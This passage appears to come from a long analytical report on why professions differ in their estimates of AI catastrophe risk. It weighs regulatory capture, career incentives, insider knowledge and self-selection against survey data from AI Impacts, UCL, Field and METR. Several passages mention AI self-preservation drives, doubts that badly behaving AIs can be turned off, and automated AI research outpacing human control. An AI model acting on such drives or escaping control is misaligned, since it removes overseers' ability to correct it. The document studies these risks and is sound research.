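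Kayser-Bril's explanation fits this lobbying better. He thinks the companies talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, and so avoid regulation. He points out that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the language of extinction in September 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Critics who want to use both theories need to say which companies each one applies to, because a company can't use the same warning both to bring about regulation and to prevent it, unless it is seeking one law while trying to block a different one.

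The accusers have interests too. Andreessen invests in start-ups, and LeCun chairs AMI Labs, an AI company. Both could gain if governments left open models alone. The capture theory can't explain the fears of researchers who own no part of a large AI company. Yandle would say it doesn't have to, because those researchers are what he calls Baptists, people who sincerely support regulation that others profit from.

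### Careers and standing in AI safety

Andreessen also suspects some of the Baptists of self-interest. He writes that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that we should treat their statements accordingly. Yampolskiy makes the opposite argument about developers, that their jobs give them a reason to play down the risk. Safety researchers might lose their jobs if AI turned out to be harmless, while developers would keep theirs.

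Funding can give such a researcher a reason to estimate a high risk, because a donor who ranks causes by the probability of a disaster multiplied by its harm will value the same project ten times as highly at a 10% risk as at 1%. Reputation may matter more. Someone who has spent fifteen years warning about AI, and whose friends and invitations all come from that work, would find it painful to conclude that the danger was small. LeCun blames the effective altruism movement, which he calls "a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself". He notes that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy. Amodei denies being an adherent of the movement.

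Critics also suspect research about AI risk of this bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers distrusted a large survey partly because its funders had links to effective altruism. The survey's lead researcher replied that she had written at length against the argument that AI poses an extinction risk.

Andreessen applies the label far too broadly. One of the links behind his phrase about people "paid to attack AI" leads to a Stanford report. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated the essay, found that the report was written by researchers who already worked at Stanford and who described many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. A salaried professor who studies the benefits and risks of a technology doesn't depend on finding it dangerous the way the director of a campaign against it does.

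People who depend on grants also have a reason to avoid the highest estimates. Donors pay for work that might reduce the danger, so the most profitable opinion is that the risk is large but research can lower it. Someone who says disaster is nearly certain whatever anybody does gives donors little reason to fund their work. Career interest therefore explains an estimate of 20% better than it explains Yampolskiy's 99%.

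The usual reply is that people were warning about AI before they had a financial interest in doing so. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* points to academics and researchers with "zero corporate incentives" who warned about AI years before today's companies existed. According to the record on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", though he said chief executives may sometimes exaggerate.

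This reply works better against claims about corporate motives than against claims about career motives. The careers of people who founded charities to study dangerous AI have depended on the subject being important since the charities began. Better counterexamples are people whose careers didn't depend on the danger when they changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton was already one of the most honoured people in computer science when he left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Bengio also became alarmed that year, two years before he had a safety laboratory to raise money for.

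### Threatened workers and licensed professions

Yandle thought that workers, as well as companies, want regulators to give them "protection from competition, from technological change" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2025). He adds in the same passage that a carefully made rule can provide this while the public believes the rule serves everyone. On this theory, an illustrator who says "AI will take my commissions" can expect some sympathy, but one who says "AI is dangerous" gives people who never buy illustrations a reason to care. The theory could apply to writers, actors, translators and anyone else whose work AI can imitate.

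In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, Andreessen predicts that doctors' licensing, teachers' unions and similar institutions "will basically outlaw" AI in their fields. But calling AI unreliable protects those jobs better than warning about superintelligence does. A doctor who wants to keep AI out of the clinic can say that it misdiagnoses patients, and a novelist can say that it steals and writes badly. People who fear extinction usually have to believe that AI will become better than doctors and novelists at nearly everything, which neither profession wants its clients to think.

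So professional interest gives threatened workers a reason to stress errors, theft and unemployment, but much less reason to stress human extinction. For example, Seymour, a writer, and Serazio, a professor of communication, are critics whose own work is highly exposed to AI, and both treat talk of extinction as advertising. Anger about a lost income might spread to every other question about AI, including extinction, but then the cause would be resentment rather than strategy. The theory also doesn't explain why a plumber, whose job is less exposed, or a retired scientist, who has no job to protect, would worry about AI.

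### Where exaggeration should show up

If people knowingly exaggerate AI risk for professional gain, their public estimates should be higher than their private ones. An executive who says 25% on stage should give a lower number in an anonymous survey or a message to a friend. Coxon reports that many of his former colleagues privately expect the worst, which would be evidence against knowing exaggeration if he is right. The prediction doesn't apply to people who exaggerate sincerely, because motivated reasoning raises their private estimates too.

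To detect sincere exaggeration, researchers would have to compare people who know equally much about AI but differ in how much they gain from alarm about it. If funding biases judgment, researchers who depend on donors worried about AI should give higher risk estimates than those with general university funding. If warnings help sell products, staff who pitch to investors should give higher estimates than engineers with the same knowledge and no shares. If companies are seeking regulatory capture, those that keep their models closed should express more alarm than those that publish them, and their alarm should rise when lawmakers are debating a bill that would hurt open models.

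On this view, warnings should also grow stronger as the money at stake grows. Sam Altman's record partly contradicts this. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, while running a very valuable company, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. Amodei, who is in the same business, has kept warning throughout, so the two cases don't settle the question.

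The safety researchers most useful for testing this view would be those who leave the field for unrelated work. If professional interest inflates their estimates of AI risk, those estimates should fall once their income and standing no longer depend on AI being dangerous. If someone still sees a 20% chance of catastrophe after five years of designing battery software, a grant can't be the reason, though reluctance to admit a mistake might be.

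## The view that knowledge and self-selection explain the differences

Someone who leaves AI safety for unrelated work and stays just as worried may have learned something in the old job that most people don't know. Or they may have already been worried before they applied, and applied for that reason. Neither explanation involves bias. If the effects of knowledge and self-selection are large enough, professions could disagree widely about AI risk even if all their members judged it honestly.

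### What people inside AI companies can see

Staff at frontier AI companies work with models the public has not seen, and they know how much those models speed up their own research. Outsiders mostly had to guess until METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got a closer look. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its researchers access to their most capable internal models. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

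METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. The figures are rough. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different methods, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

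Several outsiders changed their minds after reading this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was speeding up AI research much more than he had realised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when a company would prefer AI doing the research alone to the best human team working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given even odds of it happening before 2029. Five days after METR published, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. New information explains such a quick change much better than a new financial interest does. The evidence would be stronger if sceptics had changed their minds too, but Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Davidson had already published models of how AI might rapidly improve itself.

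People who see the same evidence can still disagree. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Greater knowledge can't explain a disagreement between people who have seen the same data. Motive could explain it, but so could honest differences in interpretation, since METR found that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

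First-hand experience can also mislead. The Decoder reports that 130 Anthropic employees estimated in March 2026 how much a new model had increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, but the company thought the true figure was lower. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

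### What outsiders may see better

In December 2024 Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, three critics of AI hype, argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* against deferring to insiders at all. They wrote that private access gives companies an advantage of "at most a few months", because rivals are close behind and some of them publish their models. A few months matter little in a three-year forecast. Whistleblowers who came forward turned out to be relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. Technical expertise doesn't give insiders much of an advantage either, since academics have it too and the future of AI also depends on business and politics. Industry leaders were too optimistic about self-driving cars for years, for example, and their knowledge of the technology could not help them predict how far the public would tolerate experiments on its roads.

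METR's findings weaken the argument about private information. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a four-month lead now represents as much progress as an eight-month lead did before. Davidson had underestimated what was happening inside the company, even though he studies this subject.

The argument about the outside world is stronger. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that developers have to let a product such as a travel-booking agent fail in real use before it can improve. This takes time, and customers may not want to be the test subjects. A hospital manager may therefore predict the adoption of medical AI better than the engineer who built it. But slow adoption would delay unemployment more than it would delay an accident with a model used only inside the company that built it.

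Outsiders can also understand the technology without knowing the arguments for worrying about it. The least concerned experts in Field's survey were the least familiar with safety concepts, though this may be because people who are already worried read more about safety.

### How self-selection separates groups

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, half expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Of the researchers who expect it, 20% join an AI company, compared with only 5% of the others.

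| | Expect transformative AI | Don't expect it | Share who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 400 | 475 | 46% |

A survey would find a gap of 34 points between staff and outsiders, even though employment changed nobody's mind. Because believers are four times as likely to join, the odds that a staff member is a believer are four times those in the whole field, or 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. If only a tenth of the field were believers, the same joining rates would make them 31% of staff and 9% of outsiders. Something like this may be happening, since staff interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that "deep believers" often join the companies from academia.

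People also leave, and this can reverse the difference in how worried the groups are. Suppose 30% of the believers, inside and outside the company, think AI is very dangerous, and none of the others do. At first, 30 of the 125 staff are alarmed (24%), compared with 120 of the 875 outsiders (14%). If half the alarmed staff then resign and go to work at universities and charities, 15 of the remaining 110 staff are alarmed (14%), compared with 135 of the 890 outsiders (15%). The staff are now slightly less alarmed than the outsiders, even though nobody has changed their mind.

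Some alarmed people leave, as Coxon did, while others join, as Christiano did. People who think the danger is high also have more reason to become safety researchers. If a general forecaster becomes alarmed and moves into safety work, the average estimate among the remaining forecasters falls.

We can't learn from selection who is right, or why the believers first held their view. If a company recruited only people who believed a theory, the table would look the same whether the theory was true or false.

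### The influence of colleagues

Once selection has filled a workplace with like-minded people, they can influence newcomers. In the first example, a recruit with no opinion would meet four believers for every non-believer at the company, but slightly more non-believers than believers elsewhere. If eight out of ten colleagues say that transformative AI is close, that sounds like eight separate confirmations, but it is closer to one if they all got the idea from the same demonstration. Sceptics in a university department may likewise base their doubts on the same few failed predictions.

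This influence can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Colleagues can bring a newcomer's opinion closer to the team's by sharing surprising test results, which passes on knowledge, or by laughing at a reasonable doubt, which only applies pressure. So recruits' coming to agree with their colleagues doesn't show that the colleagues are right.

### How researchers could separate the causes

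To tell these causes apart from self-interest, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly, starting before they take a job.

For example, graduate students who later join AI companies might put the risk at 20%, and those who don't might put it at 10%. Two years later, the joiners say 26% and the others 14%. The gap is now 12 points, but 10 of them were there before anyone started work. The others' estimates also rose by 4 points, presumably because of the news, so employment probably explains only 2 points of the joiners' 6-point rise. Comparing the joiners with people who turned down or narrowly missed an offer would be even better, since the two groups probably started with similar views.

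Those 2 points could come from knowledge, colleagues or self-interest. To test for knowledge, a company could recruit outside volunteers and show a random half of them what its staff see, under a promise of confidentiality. If staff differ from outsiders because they know more, the volunteers with access should move towards the staff's estimates. Researchers could also compare people with different ties to the same company. An accountant there may own shares but know little about unreleased models, while an outside contractor who tests those models knows about them but owns no shares.

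It would also help to ask people about matters in which their employer has no stake, such as the chance of a nuclear war this century. If safety researchers give unusually high estimates for these too, their AI estimates may partly reflect a gloomy temperament that drew them to the field. If only their AI estimates are unusual, temperament is an unlikely cause, but knowledge and motive both remain possible. Short-term technical questions with no commercial importance would test knowledge more directly, because insiders who know more should get more of them right.

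### When knowledge and motive act together

The causes may be hard to separate even with good data. While Ilya Sutskever was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money, he was a prominent advocate of scaling, or improving models by making them bigger. By late 2024 he was running a start-up with much less capital than OpenAI, and said that the age of scaling was over. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that self-interest explains the change. But three leading developers had also reportedly run into trouble with their next models, which gave anyone a good reason to reconsider.

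People's beliefs about AI can lead them to acquire the financial interest that critics later say caused those beliefs. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy will value an AI company's shares more highly, so they are more likely to accept a job that pays in shares. Surveys would then show that people with more shares expect AI to have a larger economic effect, even if owning shares changed nobody's views.

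Companies also have an interest in what outsiders know. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. This is easier to do because METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free tokens for using its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

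The assumption that insiders know best has failed before. House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later assumed that the bankers who turned mortgages into securities had seen the crash coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes. A banker whose bonus depends on mortgages may praise them at work without believing in them, but has good reason to be careful with their own house.

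Cheng and colleagues compared 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The mortgage managers did not sell before the crash. During the boom they bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones. From 2000 to 2010, their buying and selling cost them about 3.8 percentage points of return compared with keeping the homes they started with. The analysts and the lawyers lost about 2 points per group. The researchers could not see everything the managers owned, so some managers may have bet against housing in other ways.

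The managers apparently believed in what they were selling, which is evidence against deliberate deception. Incentives may still have influenced them, because beliefs and incentives can reinforce each other, as Cheng and colleagues stress. A lender with little reason to check borrowers will check even less carefully if they expect house prices never to fall. Working close to the technology won't help AI company staff see its dangers if they resemble these managers, and they will expect too much from it too soon if they resemble the executives who promised self-driving cars.

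### What the view predicts about surveys

If knowledge explains the differences, staff and outsiders should disagree most about systems that only staff have seen. The gap should narrow once companies release those systems or publish their data. Two people with the same access should give similar estimates, regardless of how many shares each owns. Employees who leave should keep their views at first and move towards those of outsiders only as their knowledge goes out of date.

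If self-selection explains the differences, new recruits should already judge AI risk differently from outsiders on their first day, and the gap should barely grow afterwards. People who resign over the danger should have been more alarmed than their colleagues long before they resigned, and their views should change little when they sell their shares.

Both explanations suggest that staff at AI companies will expect powerful AI sooner than most outsiders do. Whether they will also be more afraid of it depends on how many alarmed employees have already left, and on whether those who remain are reassured by what they have seen of their company's safety work.

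## Do AI company researchers and academics judge the risk differently?

In the largest survey to compare their risk estimates, company researchers and academics both gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It reached 18,459 of them, offered each $50, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in October 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

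### What the AI Impacts survey could detect

Respondents also answered a broader question about the long run. They had to assume that somebody will build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity. These were the median probabilities:

| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
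| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Company researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics about the good outcomes, but both groups gave the worst outcome the same chance. The bottom row therefore shows no sign that company researchers were dismissing or exaggerating the danger.

The two groups could still differ even though their medians are the same. Across the whole sample, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability below 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median falls among the remaining fifth, who gave it at least 5% but less than 10%. If 49% of company researchers and 39% of academics had answered below 5%, both medians could still be 5%. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check for such a difference by comparing the full distributions.

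"Industry" here also covers much more than the frontier AI companies. If a tenth of the industry group worked at those companies and all of them answered 50%, the group's median would be the 56th percentile of everyone else's answers, which would probably still be 5%. We can therefore learn little from the result about the people whose salaries and shares critics complain about most.

Company researchers were also less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of people who had and hadn't taken part, and found that company researchers were 61% as common among participants as among non-participants. This barely affects the overall median, because company researchers and academics gave the same median answer. But the lower response rate would distort the comparison between the two groups if the calmest company researchers ignored the survey, or if the most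 alarmed ones didn't reply for fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

A more common complaint is that people worried about AI were more willing to answer the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives good reasons to doubt that this produced the 5% median. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. The median was still 5% among respondents who had discussed the social impact of smarter-than-human machines no more than a few times.

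### Differences that had little to do with employer

Respondents' answers differed more by where they had taken their first degree than by whether they worked in industry. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% for those who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. The median was also higher among people who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" (9%) than among those who had thought about it little (5%).

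Grace and colleagues point out that this could be a selection effect. They report that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave the worst outcome more than a 10% chance. That can't be right, because elsewhere they report a median of 5% for the same group and outcome. The gap between 9% and 5% is more reliable.

Bengio's account of his own past suggests that researchers who have invested more of their lives in AI might be more reluctant to see it as dangerous. The responses show a slight pattern of this kind. Of all respondents, 58% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with twenty or more years in their current field. These researchers may have been protecting their life's work, or they may have remembered earlier predictions about AI that came to nothing. Among researchers with at least 10,000 citations, the share was 56%, closer to the overall figure.

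All these gaps are small compared with the disagreement inside each group. Two academics chosen at random could easily differ by ten or twenty points, while the medians for academia and industry were the same. In 2023, knowing that an AI researcher worked for a company was almost no help in predicting their estimate of extinction risk.

### What researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer

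In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people picked at random from those who had written AI papers posted online since 2020. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of those sent. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for the probability of a disaster, and sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories.

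Respondents most often named malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics poll of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

About 77% of the UCL sample worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked for companies or governments. O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' views to vary by employer because employers have different incentives, so they compared the answers by sector. Company researchers agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also less likely to name environmental damage as their main worry (0% against 2%), and AI companies face criticism over their electricity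 use. Both results fit the view that professional interest leads people to dismiss AI's harms.

Other results don't fit that view. Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%), although their employers have more to gain from it. They were also slightly more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9% compared with 7%).

The question about copyright was the most useful for testing self-interest. AI companies save money if they can train their models on any publicly available text or images, yet 43% of researchers in industry thought companies should need explicit permission from the original creator, close to the 47% in academia. Many of the industry researchers probably work for companies that don't train large models, so the question may not have affected their employers much. Still, the result shows that working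 in industry doesn't reliably lead researchers to favor the cheaper policy for AI companies.

The UCL team don't compare the sectors on existential risk, and their survey was poorly suited to doing so. About 126 people, or 3.4% of respondents, gave existential risk as an answer. If people in both sectors were equally likely to give it, fewer than 30 of those 126 worked outside universities. A sample that small could fail to show clearly that existential worry was 50% more common in one sector than in the other.

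### Why the wording of a question matters so much

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* treats its survey result as evidence against widespread existential worry, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". Yet most respondents to the AI Impacts survey had given extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance. The two findings are compatible because a person can consider a danger real without it being their main worry.

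A researcher who thinks AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing human extinction might well name misinformation as their single greatest worry. If every AI researcher held this view and answered that way, the UCL survey would show no existential worry, while the AI Impacts survey would show a median risk of 5%.

The two surveys agree fairly well about which worries are most widespread. When AI Impacts asked respondents to rate eleven scenarios, the most common worry was the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. Even among the AI Impacts respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

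The UCL categories make existential worry look rarer than it was. The team counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent in the last category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans", very close to the outcome AI Impacts asked about. The five categories total 12%, which is still a small minority but over three times the headline figure. The true share is probably lower than 12%, because one answer could be counted in up to three categories and some of these worries were about harms short of catastrophe.

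Asking for a probability causes different distortions. It draws the respondent's attention to extinction, and someone who thinks the chance is tiny may type 1% or 5% because those feel like small numbers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Their estimates were much lower if they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, which may partly protect them from this effect.

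The AI Impacts survey contains a clear example of the problem. One random group of respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or a similar loss of power, and another estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But the median estimate was 10% for the second event and 5% for the first. Some of the gap could be chance, since similar shares of the two groups, 51% and 47%, answered at least 10%.

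Forecasts of when AI will outperform people depend just as much on how the question is asked. Some respondents named the number of years until machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability that this would happen within fixed numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116.

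In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. So the share of AI researchers who seem worried about catastrophe depends on how worry is measured. It could be the 3% who call it their greatest worry, the 36% who agree it is plausible, or the 58% who give it a probability of at least 5%.

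This makes it unsafe to compare academics in one survey with company staff in another. Comparing the two groups within one survey is safer because both answered the same question, so the wording would create a false difference only if it affected one group more than the other.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a much lower response rate and reported no effort to reduce or measure the bias this might cause. The AI Impacts survey is better for comparing employers because it asked both company researchers and academics about extinction and published each group's answers, although Scientific American reported doubts about its funders.

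### Whether sceptics just don't know the arguments

Field tried to find out why experts disagree, and suggested that many sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the research on AI safety. He emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Academics made up 66% of the sample, people in industry 16% and AI safety researchers 9%. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them:

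| Statement | Academia | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

People in industry were a little less worried than academics on the first two statements, but a little more sympathetic to safety concerns on the last two. The industry group had fewer than 20 members, and individual answers typically varied by more than a point, so chance alone could easily produce gaps of 0.3. Even so, people in industry surprisingly rejected the complaint about safety work most firmly, though they are the most likely to have a product launch delayed by that work.

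The safety researchers' answers are very different from everyone else's, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. But most of these researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. People who think AI is harmless rarely apply for such a fellowship, so self-selection must explain at least part of the gap.

Field measured experts' familiarity with four concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves. Russell's argument about the off switch is an example. Field writes in his summary that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

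People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The difference between groups looks larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

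Safety researchers may account for much of that gap. About 26 respondents would have been familiar with scalable oversight, and the 15% of them who trusted the off switch would be four people. If all ten or so safety researchers were familiar with the concept and none of them trusted the off switch, as their average rating of 1.29 roughly implies, those four would be a quarter of the remaining 16. Leaving out the safety researchers would then shrink the gap between people who knew the concept and people who didn't from 26 points to 16, even if learning the concept had changed nobody's mind.

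Treating familiarity with this vocabulary as a measure of knowledge also risks begging the question. People who take AI risk seriously invented most of the terms, so knowing them is partly a sign of belonging to their circle. Someone who can explain what "Mercury in retrograde" means is more likely than average to believe in astrology, but this doesn't show that people who doubt astrology lack knowledge. People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

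Field also asked about ordinary machine-learning concepts, and the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with them. A sceptic could use the same method to argue the opposite, that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. To test knowledge fairly, researchers could ask people on each side to explain the other side's best arguments.

An experiment within the survey tested the effect of knowledge more directly. Field randomly assigned respondents to read a short passage by Russell on alignment, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older essay on dangerous technologies, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the arguments should have changed some minds. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only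 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a semester's course might have more effect.

### Interviews about automating AI research

Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team separated frontier AI companies from the rest of industry. Field and colleagues did, but with far fewer people. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI systems that could do AI research themselves. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

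Company staff mostly saw a clear path to such systems. They expected models to become very good at coding, then carry out parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects without people. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will. The former company staff were split. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

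The interviewees disagreed less about the danger. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least four of the nine academics must have been among them, since only 16 interviewees worked outside academia. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would make every other AI risk worse. The least worried interviewees were mostly academics.

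The company researchers were more worried than the academics, which is the opposite of what we would expect if company salaries made people dismiss AI risk. The difference fits the theory that companies exaggerate the danger, but deliberate exaggeration is unlikely because the interviews were anonymous and couldn't help anyone sell shares. Company researchers may sincerely overestimate the risk, they may know more about it, or people who were already worried may be more likely to join the companies.

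The interviewees offered several explanations. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had heard many arguments against rapid progress over the years, and "they just turned out to be false". This explanation attributes insiders' views to what they have learned, though people tend to remember their opponents' failed predictions better than their own. More sceptical participants thought companies had an incentive to over-promise because they depend on investors.

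Academics also have professional reasons to be cautious. One doctoral student said that anyone at a university who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described a culture in which people who don't criticise seem ignorant. A company researcher said that academics fear losing funding if they discuss such things, whereas leaders at the researcher's own company encourage it. The researcher's view of universities is an outsider's, so it is weaker evidence than the student's.

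If raising AI risk can damage an academic's reputation, university researchers are under pressure to be sceptical. People who allege bias usually treat them as neutral and focus on those who work for companies or take money from worried donors. Ridicule may affect what academics say to colleagues more than what they believe, which would help explain why academics and company researchers gave the same median answer when AI Impacts surveyed them anonymously.

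The AI systems discussed would do the interviewees' jobs. One professor said companies would no longer need so many researchers: "You become irrelevant." But only six of the 25 interviews included concern about losing work or human relevance. Academics and company staff both do AI research, so both groups' jobs are highly exposed to AI, and that exposure can't easily explain why they disagree about the path ahead.

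Working in AI may affect how both groups see their own work, though. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most popular category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by health care with 56 and management with 49. Respondents may have chosen their own field out of professional pride, because they know its difficulties best, or because they think people will be needed to build the machines that replace other workers. The question they skipped most often was about when AI research would be automated, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

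The interviews are weak evidence about averages. Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and about one in seven of the 182 people they invited took part. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and the other ten through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. The academics in the sample had therefore probably thought about the subject more than most academics have, and the real divide could be wider than it appears in the interviews.

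The study included seven company researchers, so if five of them saw a clear path, two changing their minds would turn a large majority into a minority. One researcher developed the categories alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the interviews for the comparisons by employer. The study is much better at showing what reasons people give than how common each opinion is.

### Opinions in 2026

Since those interviews, many more company employees have expressed concern in public. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 people from frontier AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond our ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that could lose value if governments used those methods,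 so an interest in dismissing risk doesn't easily explain the statement.

The request was moderate, however. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but didn't commit themselves or their employers to doing so. They also chose to sign, while colleagues who disagreed could ignore the statement. Well over a thousand people inside the companies were concerned enough to sign, but the statement can't show whether company staff are more worried than academics.

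By November, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate and 39% a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but part of the difference could come from the wording. A person might feel more optimistic about slower progress and still oppose imposing it.

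An overall majority also provides very little information about how views differ by employer. If three-quarters of a sample were academics and 60% of them favoured slowing or stopping, the total in favour would pass half whether a little over 20% of the company researchers agreed or all of them did.

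## Do professional groups differ in forecasting studies?

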